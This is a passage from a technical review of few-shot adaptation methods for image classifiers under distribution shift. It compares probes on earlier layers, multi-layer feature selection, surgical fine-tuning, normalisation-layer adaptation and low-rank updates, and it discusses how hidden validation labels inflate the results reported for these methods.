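Now suppose that a later layer pulls the old examples together, to 0.5 and 1.5, and leaves the new ones where they were. The two averages become 0.5 and 2.25, and the score rises to 3.5. The reason is easier to see after rewriting the score in terms of the spread of each set. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the average squared distances of the old and new examples from their own means, and $\Delta$ is the distance between the two means, then

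$$\mathrm{sens}_l=\frac{|V_B-V_A+\Delta^2|}{2V_A}.$$

The score can therefore rise because the new examples have moved or spread out, or because the old ones have bunched together.

On CelebA and MultiCelebA, minority groups had much higher scores at layer 8 than at the intermediate layers, while majority groups' scores changed less. A second measure, which compares histograms of each feature for old and new examples, gave broadly similar results, but it is noisy for small groups. For MultiCelebA it sorts 40 examples into 40 bins, so if the values were spread evenly, two samples from the same distribution would differ by about 0.5 by chance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

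All of this evidence is correlational. Late layers have higher sensitivity and lower accuracy, but no experiment changes a layer's sensitivity while keeping its other properties fixed. The explanation also fits the source-only results better than the few-shot ones. A probe fitted on held-out target examples never uses the distorted features that the network gives its own training examples, so the distance between those features and the features of new examples should not matter directly. Yet earlier layers had an advantage even with few target labels.

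### Neural collapse and the tunnel effect

Two known patterns in deep networks could explain why late layers are more sensitive. The first is neural collapse, in which each class's training features shrink towards their mean. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports it in networks trained long after they stopped making errors on the training data. In the formula above, collapse makes $V_A$ small and the sensitivity score large. Complete collapse would also erase the differences within a class, such as those between groups or subtypes.

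*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings where stronger collapse on the training data goes with worse performance on test data and new tasks. Uselis and Oh found that a ResNet-18 was most collapsed at layer 8, even on corrupted images. But collapse did not explain the gains from last-layer retraining that Hill and colleagues studied.

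The second pattern, reported in *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023), is that large networks split into two parts. The first part, the extractor, produces features that a linear classifier can separate into classes. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress these features and add little accuracy. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on layer 7 reached 95% of the final accuracy. Inside the tunnel, the number of directions in which the features vary appreciably fell to about the number of classes.

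The compression barely affects performance on the original task but hurts it on others. When Masarczyk and colleagues fitted probes for ten classes that the network had not trained on, the last layer before the tunnel usually worked best. Training on fewer classes made the tunnel longer. Many group-shift tasks have only two classes, so networks trained on them may have long tunnels.

Tunnel strength also depends on pretraining and on the size and variety of the training images. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes. They measured tunnel strength by the share of the best layer's accuracy that the last-layer features retain. If the best layer scores 80% on a new dataset and the last-layer features score 60%, the network retains 75%, which counts as a strong tunnel. The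 tunnel was strong in 39 of the 64 networks and negligible in four. More classes, larger images, and random cropping and flipping of the training images weakened it. Cropping and flipping raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%.

Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks pretrained on ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. This may explain why Uselis and Oh's results vary so much between datasets. Their CIFAR experiments use small images, which favour tunnels. Their Waterbirds networks are ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, and the earlier layer gained only 0.1 points with all the target labels. This explanation is a guess, because Harun and colleagues say that nobody had yet studied biased datasets.

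### Vision transformers

Earlier layers helped much less in the vision transformers that Uselis and Oh tested. They compared the two kinds of network on coloured digits and corrupted photographs. With plentiful target labels, the gains over last-layer retraining were:

| Data | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 16.8 points | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10C | 6.3 points | 1.3 points |
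| CIFAR-100C | 1.6 points | −0.2 points |

Classifying from earlier layers helped the transformers somewhat when labels were few, but again less than it helped ResNets. Uselis and Oh did not run transformers on Waterbirds, CelebA or MultiCelebA, so the large few-shot gains on group shifts were all measured on ResNets.

In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) fitted probes throughout a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, using 11 image datasets. The further a dataset seemed to be from the pretraining data, the worse the final layers did relative to the middle ones. After they trained the whole network on the dataset, the last layer was the best again.

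They also found that the position inside a layer matters. The feedforward part of each transformer layer expands the features to four times their number, applies an activation function and shrinks them again. On photographs with speckle noise, a probe on the expanded features reached 63.4% at its best layer, compared with 59.8% for the usual layer output. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the usual output did better, with 92.1% compared with 85.3% for the expanded features.

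*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026), the larger follow-up, covers 15 vision models and 18 datasets. Choosing the best layer and the best position within it improved on the usual last-layer output by up to 10 points. Choosing only the layer recovered about 32% of the available gain on average. Always using the final layer's expanded features recovered 42% and required no search, but it beat the usual output in only 64% of cases.

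The possible gains were larger on harder datasets and smaller for models with more pretraining. Classifying from the best position removed 15.7% of the errors for the model family with the least pretraining and 7.6% for the family with the most. These figures are upper limits because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best position by test accuracy. They describe the link between pretraining and the gains as observational.

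They also tested nine language models on 24 text-classification tasks. Features from about 60% of the way through the network, taken just before the feedforward part, scored 2.4 points higher on average than the usual final output. This suggests that earlier layers might help with text tasks such as MultiNLI and CivilComments, but neither 2026 study tested group shifts with a spurious feature. Both describe a shift between the pretraining data and a new task. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the network trains on the task itself, and only the proportions of the groups change.

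### Combining several layers

A classifier can use features from all layers instead of one. This avoids guessing which layer holds the core feature, but the additional features increase estimation error.

The worked example shows the trade-off. With four group-balanced labels, one layer gives 79% accuracy, and memorised noise adds a variance of 1.25 to each score. Now add a second layer with the same amount of independent noise:

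- If the second layer has no information about the bird, the noise variance doubles to 2.5 and accuracy falls to 73%.
- If the second layer has a copy of the bird feature, the bird's contribution to the score doubles as well, and accuracy rises to 86%.

Adding layers therefore helps only if they contribute enough useful signal for their noise. Head2Toe, a method from Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, tries to keep the signal and discard the noise by selecting individual features:

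1. Average the output of each layer over small regions to shorten it, and scale each layer's features to the same overall length.
2. Join all the layers into one vector. For a ResNet-50 this can have 1.7 million entries.
3. Fit a linear classifier on the whole vector with a group-lasso penalty.
4. Rank the features by the size of their weights and keep only the top fraction.
5. Fit a new linear classifier on the features that remain.

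If $w_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $i$ for class $j$, the penalty is

$$\sum_i s_i,\qquad s_i=\sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}.$$

The penalty pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together, and $s_i$ is the feature's relevance score. When the classifier outputs a single score for two classes, the penalty reduces to the L1 penalty in DFR.

Evci and colleagues tested the method on 19 image tasks with 1,000 labels each, using networks pretrained on ImageNet. Average accuracy was:

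| Features | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 57.0% | 52.8% |
| All layers, no selection | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| All layers, selected features | 65.8% | 63.3% |

Most of the gain comes from adding the layers, and selection contributes another 1.5 to 2.5 points. The middle row uses a penalty on the squared weights, which already gives some protection against noise. The gains were largest on tasks unlike ImageNet. With the ResNet-50, accuracy on house numbers rose from 47.5% to 84.1%, while accuracy on pet breeds barely changed.

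Some of the benefit may come simply from having more features. In a separate test, adding the single best extra layer to the last-layer features improved accuracy by 3.5% on average. Adding the last-layer features of a second network, trained from a different random start, came within 1% of that result.

A thousand labels is also too many to count as few-shot, except on tasks with many classes. CIFAR-100 has 10 labels per class, and the scene dataset Sun397 has about 2.5. Head2Toe lowered accuracy on both by about 1.5 points with the ResNet-50, but raised it by about 3 points with the transformer. Both datasets contain natural photographs fairly similar to ImageNet, so the label count may not be the only reason for the weak results.

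Feature selection becomes unreliable when labels are very scarce. Suppose each of the 1.7 million features is on or off with equal probability, and unrelated to the label. In a sample of four, two from each class, one feature in eight would separate the classes perfectly by chance, or more than 200,000 features. With 16 examples, about 50 would still do so. Choosing one layer out of seven carries much less of this risk because there are far fewer options. Selecting features on a different task does not easily solve the problem, since most pairs of tasks shared less than 20% of their selected features, and using another task's selection usually lowered accuracy.

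In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) applied Head2Toe to group shifts. They trained a ResNet-50 on the source data, selected features from all its layers using group-balanced data, and fitted the final classifier on a balanced validation set. The results below are worst-group accuracies over five runs. HAM10000 is a collection of skin-lesion images.

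| Dataset | DFR | All-layer version |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% ± 0.7 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.8 |

The improvement on CelebA is fairly clear, but the one on HAM10000 is within the variation between runs. Hameed and colleagues call the Waterbirds result very close to DFR, although the 1.9-point drop is about four times the stated variation. Waterbirds also has the smallest gain from a single earlier layer when all the labels are available. If the last-layer features are already good enough, extra layers add mostly noise.

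Hameed and colleagues selected most of their features from the later layers, even with every layer available. When they selected on imbalanced data, more of the features came from the early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there. Early layers are therefore not clearly safer. They may hold the core feature in a more usable form, but they also hold simple shortcuts, and selection based on source labels may well pick those.

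A more recent method, *Vertical Fusion* (2026), condenses the layers of a vision transformer into one set of features. It averaged 91.4% accuracy on a range of image datasets, compared with 89.5% for the best single layer, and gained 7 points on recognising types of aircraft. Different layers evidently hold complementary information, but these are ordinary classification tasks. Combined layers remain largely untested on group shifts with only a few labels per class, where the extra features would do the most harm.

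## Changing the weights of earlier layers

A probe on an earlier layer can only use features that the frozen network already computes. If a linear classifier can't recover the core feature from them, the network has to change. Fine-tuning changes it by continuing to train some or all of the weights from their current values. This can lower the representation error, but it requires fitting millions of weights to a small sample. It can still work because the weights start from useful values and may need to change only slightly. Most methods therefore restrict which weights change, or by how much.

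### Tuning one block at a time

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, divide a network into blocks of neighbouring layers, train one block on the target labels and freeze the rest. If $\theta_i$ holds the weights of block $i$ and $S$ is the set of blocks to tune, the method solves

$$\min_{\theta_i,\; i\in S}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \ell\big(f(x_j;\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n),\,y_j\big)$$

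and leaves every other $\theta_i$ at its source-trained value. A ResNet-50 has four large blocks plus the last layer. Tuning only the last layer is a case of this method, but it starts from the existing last layer, where DFR fits a new one.

They trained each network on source data, tuned it on a small labelled target set, and used more target labels to choose the learning rate, stopping point and best block. ImageNet-C, in the second row, is ImageNet with corruptions such as blur and fog.

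| Target | Images for tuning | Before tuning | All layers | Best block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C | 1,000 | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| ImageNet-C | 5,000 | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Living-17 | 850 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| Entity-30 | 1,500 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| Waterbirds | 400 | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| CelebA | 400 | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

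The best block depends on the kind of shift. Corruptions favour the first block and unseen subtypes a middle one, but for the two spurious correlations the winner is the last layer. (The paper describes all these figures as average accuracy on the target. For Waterbirds and CelebA they are probably worst-group accuracy, because even a classifier that used only the background would average 50% on a balanced target.)

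Some of the gains are small. On Living-17, tuning only the best block beats full fine-tuning by 0.4 points, which is within the standard error. Living-17 is also an easier test here than in the original BREEDS experiments, because the ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights and so had probably already been trained on the "unseen" subtypes.

The choice of block mattered much more with a CLIP vision transformer on Living-17. Tuning the third of its four blocks gave 86.1%, compared with 77.3% for tuning everything and 72.6% for tuning the last layer. The last-layer result looks low for 50 labels per class, since Chen and colleagues reached 98.8% with five labels per class by fitting a new last layer on a different pretrained network. Part of the third block's lead may therefore come from a weak baseline.

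### Results with fewer labels

Fifty or a hundred labels per class or group is a lot for a few-shot method, but Lee and colleagues also tested smaller samples. On CIFAR-10C, tuning the first block still beat the alternatives with as little as one image per class, and its lead over full fine-tuning shrank as the sample grew. They then tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on Camelyon17 tissue images with 50 labels per class, and on FMOW satellite images of Africa with one label for each of the 62 classes. The last two columns differ in the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that they used for both source training and tuning.

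| Weights tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | FMOW, SGD | FMOW, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% |
| Embedding (first layer) | 95.6% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% | 42.6% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% | 29.2% |

On FMOW, tuning the last three blocks on 62 labels gained 9 points with SGD and 4 with AdamW, while tuning the last layer gained about 1 point with either. This is some of the best evidence that changing earlier layers can help with very few labels, but it is rather fragile. With a larger CLIP network, every choice ended between 50.1% and 52.9%, compared with 50.3% before tuning. On Camelyon17, the network trained with AdamW was already at 96.2% before tuning, which added less than a point. Choosing the learning rate and stopping point also required additional target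 labels.

### Retraining earlier layers from scratch

Kirichenko and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about earlier layers. They replaced the last layer, then progressively more of the source-trained network, with new random weights, and trained the replaced parts on the group-balanced validation data. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Layers retrained from scratch | Waterbirds | CelebA |
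|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

Most of the collapse in the last row comes from discarding the pretrained weights. Tuning all the layers on the balanced validation data for ten epochs, starting from ImageNet weights and without any source training, gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. The number of trainable weights was essentially the same as in the last row, so a few hundred images can be enough to adjust a pretrained ResNet-50 even though they are too few to train one from scratch. Retraining from scratch does not always hurt, since replacing the second-last layer of a ResNet-50, with its about one million weights, made no difference on Waterbirds.

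The two papers also agree about spurious correlations. Waterbirds and CelebA are the datasets on which Lee and colleagues found that tuning the last layer worked best. Tuning earlier blocks worked better on corruptions and unseen subtypes, which the retraining experiment did not include.

Changing earlier layers can still help under a group shift if the features are poor. Starting from ImageNet weights, tuning all the layers scored 11 points higher than DFR on CelebA but less than 1 point higher on Waterbirds. Standard DFR, which uses features trained on the source data, outperformed full tuning on both datasets. Features seem to be better when trained with plentiful source labels, even imbalanced ones, than with a few hundred balanced target labels.

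### Why the best block depends on the shift

A two-layer network shows why a change near the input calls for different repairs from a change near the output. Let

$$f(x)=v^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Bx),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and suppose the network is perfect on the source data. Lee and colleagues consider two kinds of shift.

**The inputs change.** Every target image is a distorted source image, $x_T=Ax_S$, with the same label, and $A$ is invertible.

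1. Replace the first layer $B$ with $BA^{-1}$. Then $BA^{-1}x_T=Bx_S$, so the rest of the network receives what it did before and all predictions are correct.
2. Changing only the last layer can fail. Suppose $A$ reverses the sign of every input and all the entries of $Bx_S$ are positive. On target images they are all negative, ReLU turns them into zeros, and every last layer outputs zero.

**The labels change.** The inputs stay the same, but every output is multiplied by $t$.

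1. Replace $v$ with $tv$, and all predictions are correct.
2. Changing only the first layer can fail. If $t=-1$ and the entries of $v$ are positive, the network needs negative outputs, but positive weights on non-negative features can never produce them.

A change in group proportions alters neither the images nor the labels within each group. It is closer to a change in labels, because the classifier has to reweight features it already has. Unseen subtypes need some new features, but edges and textures from the early layers remain useful, which is consistent with the success of tuning the middle blocks.

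To test the idea on a deeper network, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one block of a ResNet-26 and then tuned different parts of it:

| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
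| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Tuning the wrong block often works very badly, while tuning the whole network does less than a point worse than tuning the right block, except when the noise is in the first block. So when the kind of shift is unknown, full fine-tuning may be safer than guessing which block to tune, at least with enough labels.

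### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a less obvious drawback of full fine-tuning, called feature distortion. Training changes the features of examples like those in the training data but leaves the features of other examples roughly the same. The last layer is fitted to the changed features, so it can misclassify those other examples.

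A small linear example shows how this happens. Suppose the correct output is $y=2(x_1+x_2)$, and pretraining has produced the single feature $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$. Every training example has $x_2=0$, so only $x_1$ varies.

1. A linear probe keeps the feature and fits the last weight $v$. It finds $v=2$, which is correct for every input.
2. Full fine-tuning starts at $v=0$ and adjusts $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1=2$. It never changes $b_2$, because $x_2$ is zero in every training example.
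3. With very small gradient steps on the squared error, $b_1^2-v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. Combined with $vb_1=2$, this gives $b_1\approx1.60$ and $v\approx1.25$.
4. The network now fits the training data perfectly, but on a new example with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ it predicts 1.25, where the correct answer is 2.

Kumar and colleagues took pretrained networks and trained them on source data, either changing every layer or fitting only a linear probe. A third method, probing and then fine-tuning, uses a fitted linear probe as the starting last layer for full fine-tuning. The team tested the resulting networks on ten shifted datasets, including Living-17 and Entity-30. The first two columns of the table are averages, and the last two are accuracies on unseen subtypes.

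| Method | Source data | Shifted data | Living-17, shifted | Entity-30, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% | 82.2% | 63.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 77.8% | 60.7% |
| Probe, then fine-tune | 85.7% | 68.9% | 82.6% | 62.3% |

Full fine-tuning is about 2 points more accurate than probing on the source data and about 7 points less accurate on shifted data. A good part of the 7-point gap comes from one dataset, in which networks trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. Without that dataset, the average gap is 5 points. On the two subtype tasks, it is 4.4 and 2.5 points. Full fine-tuning was better than probing on the two targets that closely resembled their source data. Kumar and colleagues also found that it can be better when the pretrained features are poor.

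Probing first helps because the last layer then starts close to a good solution, so the features need to change much less. In the example, $v$ would start at 2, the training error would already be zero, and fine-tuning would change nothing. On Living-17, fine-tuning after a probe changed the features almost 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the features of source images more than those of the new subtypes, as the theory predicts, though only by about 13%. Stopping training earlier is not a substitute for probing. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the shifted test data, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing 67.1%.

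The method also works on text. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found that probing first generally changed the features less and gave better accuracy under distribution shift than full fine-tuning alone.

These networks were trained on source data without any target labels, so the 7-point loss does not estimate what happens in few-shot adaptation. If the few labels come from the target, distortion can affect only what the sample misses, such as a group or a kind of image. Probing first is also less reliable in that case, because a probe fitted on four target labels may be a poor starting point, and the source-trained last layer could be a better one.

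### Forgetting what the small sample leaves out

Lee and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that tuning one layer can beat tuning all of them. Half of their target examples come from the source distribution, and the other half lie in directions absent from the source data. With three inputs, our example becomes $y=2(x_1+x_2+x_3)$. Source training gives $v=2$ and $b=(1,1,0)$ because the source data vary in $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not in $x_3$. The small target sample happens to include examples of $x_1$ and $x_3$ but none of $x_2$.

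1. Tuning only the first layer raises $b_3$ from 0 to 1 and leaves everything else alone. The network is now correct for all three inputs, including the one missing from the sample.
2. Tuning both layers raises $b_3$ and $v$ together and lowers $b_1$ to compensate. It ends with $v\approx2.17$ and $b_1=b_3\approx0.92$.
3. The sample contains nothing that would correct $b_2$, so the prediction for $x_2$ drifts from 2 to 2.17. The network has forgotten a little of what it learned from the source data.

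The theorem covers linear networks with noiseless labels, and its proof that full fine-tuning fails uses a single feature, as here. The sample must be smaller than the number of source directions but large enough to cover the new ones. The proof requires more than $10\,d\log(2/\delta)$ target examples, where $d$ is the number of new directions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, or about 37 examples per new direction for a 5% chance of failure. This is more than necessary, since with one new direction a single example of it is enough, and four random target examples include one 94% of the time.

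### Choosing the block automatically

Trying each block takes one training run per block, plus labelled target data to compare the results. Lee and colleagues tested two rules that avoid the extra runs. The more successful one, Auto-RGN, computes a relative gradient norm for each set of weights in the network:

$$\mathrm{RGN}=\frac{\|g\|_2}{\|\theta\|_2},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the target loss with respect to the weights $\theta$. A large value means that the target labels call for a large change relative to the size of the weights. At each epoch the rule scales these values to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies the learning rate by them, so that weights with low values barely move. The other rule, Auto-SNR, freezes weights whose gradients disagree too much from one example to the next.

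Auto-RGN matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets that Lee and colleagues used to compare the rules, with gains of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10C and 1.3 on Entity-30. On Waterbirds and CelebA, which have group shifts with spurious features, it scored the same as full fine-tuning, 2 and 4 points below tuning only the last layer. Auto-SNR was less reliable. On a version of CIFAR-10 with swapped labels, it reached 17.3%, compared with 85.9% for full fine-tuning and 93.8% for tuning the best block.

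Small differences between blocks may also be noise. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) tested all 35 ways to choose three of seven layer groups for repairing an image classifier with 453 test errors. The combination picked by a diagnostic had removed a net 22 errors in an earlier experiment, but removed only 9 under the standard procedure. The paper recommends comparing any proposed rule with all the alternatives. The choice of groups still mattered, since tuning those the diagnostic ranked lowest added 13 to 20 errors.

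### Adjusting the normalisation layers

Another way to limit estimation error is to let only a few numbers control the whole network. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each feature:

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation on the source data, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights. If scans from a new hospital are brighter, many features have a different mean, and subtracting the old $\mu$ leaves them off-centre in every later layer.

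Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift*, correct this with LCCS, the method that Xue and colleagues compared with MixPro. In its simplest form, it replaces each layer's statistics with weighted sums of the source statistics and those of the few labelled target images:

$$\mu=\eta_S\,\mu_S+\eta_T\,\mu_T,\qquad \sigma=\rho_S\,\sigma_S+\rho_T\,\sigma_T .$$

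LCCS uses the target labels only to set four coefficients in each normalisation layer. In a ResNet-50, this means adjusting 212 numbers, whereas the network has about 26 million weights, 53,120 of them in its normalisation layers. With more labels, LCCS can also use further directions in which the target images' statistics vary.

The table compares it with other updates, using 1 or 10 target labels per class. The figures are average precision for VisDA, a shift from synthetic images to photographs, and accuracy for the rest.

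| What the target labels change | PACS, 1 / 10 | Camelyon17, 1 / 10 | VisDA, 1 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.1% | 70.3% | 64.7% |
| Last layer | 82.5% / 83.8% | 70.5% / 70.5% | 67.6% / 77.4% |
| Normalisation weights | 79.0% / 85.4% | 72.6% / 90.1% | 59.1% / 74.9% |
| All layers before the last | 83.6% / 86.1% | 79.3% / 88.3% | 67.3% / 74.7% |
| LCCS | 84.4% / 88.8% | 76.6% / 90.2% | 67.8% / 79.2% |

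The clearest evidence for changing earlier layers comes from Camelyon17. With ten labels per class, retraining the last layer gained almost nothing, while adapting the normalisation layers gained about 20 points. With one label per class, training the normalisation weights directly made the network worse on the other two datasets, while LCCS improved on the original network on all three.

With one label per class, tuning all the layers before the last one, with a penalty on large weights, was also better than training the normalisation weights alone, so the number of weights is not the whole explanation. LCCS also gets some help from a new classifier. With five or more labels per class, it replaces the last layer with one that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. When Zhang and colleagues kept the original last layer, the VisDA result with ten labels fell from 79.2% to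 72.5%.

All of these targets are new domains that look different from the source data. When group proportions change, a waterbird on land looks the same as before, so new normalisation statistics have much less to correct. A similar update also failed in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026), which studies networks that approximate physical simulations. Updating only the normalisation and final layers, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training a new network from scratch.

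### Low-rank updates and other recent methods

For large models, the usual small update is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It keeps a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+UV^\top,\qquad U,V \text{ with } r \text{ columns}.$$

For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 weights, LoRA with $r=16$ trains 32,768 numbers instead of about a million. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) combines LoRA with surgical fine-tuning in models that control robots, giving each region of the network its own rank $r$ and leaving some regions frozen.

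A low-rank update can learn a shortcut as easily as a core feature. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes to prevent this by training LoRA normally, identifying one presumed spurious direction in each updated matrix, and then training again from the start without allowing movement in that direction. The theory assumes that the shortcut occupies a single direction while the task is spread over many. If the task has $r_T$ directions, the restriction removes at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{r_T}$ of the useful update, or about a quarter for 16 directions. For a task as simple as recognising hair colour, $r_T$ could be small, and the restriction might then remove much of what the classifier needs.

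Other recent methods use group information more directly. *SWiFT* (2025) tunes the feature extractor and then the last layer for a few epochs on a separate, group-balanced dataset, and scales each weight's update by the weight's contribution to bias and to accuracy. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses the text network to guess each image's spurious attribute, then trains only the text prompt, keeping both the image and text networks frozen. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* trains less than 0.01% of a large model's parameters and reports higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods that also lacked group labels for the training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tunes two vision-language models with rank-16 LoRA on examples of spurious correlations and compares them with models tuned on ordinary examples.

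None of this work seems to compare LoRA with last-layer retraining on Waterbirds or CelebA with 2 to 16 target labels per class. The case for low-rank updates in that setting still relies mainly on results from other kinds of shift.

Tuning more weights does not stop a model from relying on a shortcut if the tuning data contain the same shortcut. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a chest X-ray classifier in which one component responded to annotations in the corners of 123 test images (61.5%). After the researchers tuned the last two layers on data with the same annotation habits, 122 of those images were still affected. After they tuned all 12 layers, 121 of them were still affected, and the share of all test images affected had risen slightly to 62.5%.

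## Choosing settings without spare target labels

Each of these methods has settings, such as a penalty, a number of directions, a mixing weight, or a layer. Researchers usually choose the values that give the best accuracy on a validation set of extra labelled target examples, but leave those examples out of the headline label count. A result reported as using four target labels may therefore depend on hundreds of them.

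Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods for spurious correlations use group-labelled data for tuning, even those that don't need group labels for training. In 2026, Holstege and colleagues tuned the penalty in their DFR experiment on group-labelled examples, and Odonnat and colleagues picked the best position in a network by test accuracy.

### The full label count

| Method | Target labels for fitting | Further target labels for choosing settings | Settings compared |
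|---|---|---|---|
| DFR on Waterbirds | up to 1,199 | none (half of the 1,199 first serve for tuning) | 7 |
| Plain retraining, as the baseline for Pro² | 2 to 128 per class | a validation set of unstated size | 9 |
| Pro² | 2 to 128 per class | the same validation set | 54 |
| MixPro | 2 to 16 per class | a large validation set | 45 |
| Earlier-layer probe on 3% of the balanced Waterbirds labels | 15 | 517 | up to 84 |

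DFR chooses its penalty using half of the validation set and then refits on the whole set, so it sets no labels aside permanently. Even this choice of penalty is fairly noisy. On Waterbirds, the half used for tuning has only about 66 waterbirds on each background, so an accuracy of 90% in one of those groups has a standard error of almost 4 points.

The version of DFR that refits on source data needs target labels too. It uses the validation set to choose among seven penalties and 13 ways of weighting the two classes, though it fits no model weights on that set. If the search covers every combination, it compares 91 settings.

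For Pro², Chen and colleagues try three learning rates, three penalties and six values for the number of directions, which makes 54 combinations. They also tune the stopping point on held-out target data.

Uselis and Oh fit the probe on some of the balanced target labels and use the rest to choose the layer and its settings. When they use 3% for fitting on Waterbirds, they have 34 times as many labels for choosing as for fitting. On CelebA, they use 21 labels for fitting and 707 for choosing. They try 12 combinations of learning rate and penalty for each of up to seven layers, but only 12 in total when they use just the last layer.

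The extra validation labels could have been used for training instead. On balanced Waterbirds, plain retraining needed 256 training labels to match Pro² with four, so it could have matched Pro² by adding the validation labels to its four training labels, if there were at least 252 of them. Likewise, someone who can fit the last layer on all 532 balanced Waterbirds labels gains almost nothing from an earlier layer.

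The comparisons still help show which method makes better use of a small training sample, but someone who has only that sample should expect lower accuracy than the published figures.

### Noise in a small validation set

If a classifier has a true accuracy of $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ random examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 20 points with four examples and 1.8 points with 500. With four examples, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the classifier gets all four right 41% of the time.

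If we use four examples to compare it with a classifier whose true accuracy is 60%, and break ties at random, we choose the worse classifier 27% of the time when their errors are independent. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same examples, which makes the comparison easier. But even if the worse classifier makes all of the better one's errors and some of its own, the two tie in 41% of samples, so we choose the worse one 20% of the time. With 500 examples, we would almost never choose the worse one.

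Worst-group accuracy is harder still to measure, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in each of four groups. Its measured worst-group accuracy averages 59% with four validation examples per group and about 76% with 125. A random few-shot sample may also miss a group entirely, which makes worst-group accuracy impossible to measure.

### More settings need more validation labels

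A large validation set is more helpful for a method that has more settings to choose from. Suppose the true accuracies of a method's settings vary around 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the validation noise is independent for each setting. The table gives the average true accuracy of the setting that scores best on the validation set, with ties broken at random.

| Validation examples | Best of 9 settings | Best of 54 settings |
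|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 76% |
| 16 | 78% | 79% |
| 100 | 81% | 84% |
| 500 | 82% | 86% |

The typical setting is equally good in both columns. With 500 validation examples, the method with 54 settings still leads by about 4 points, only because it has more chances to include a good one. With four examples, about a third of all settings get a perfect score, so trying more settings makes no difference.

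The true advantage of a longer search is probably smaller than this. Chen and colleagues found that Pro² is robust to the learning rate, so trying three learning rates adds little variety. All the settings also share the same validation examples, so their noise is less independent. Extra settings are therefore unlikely to explain Pro²'s gains of 12 and 17 points on balanced Waterbirds and CelebA, but they could explain a good part of the gains of 0.4 to 4.7 points on Living-17 and FMOW.

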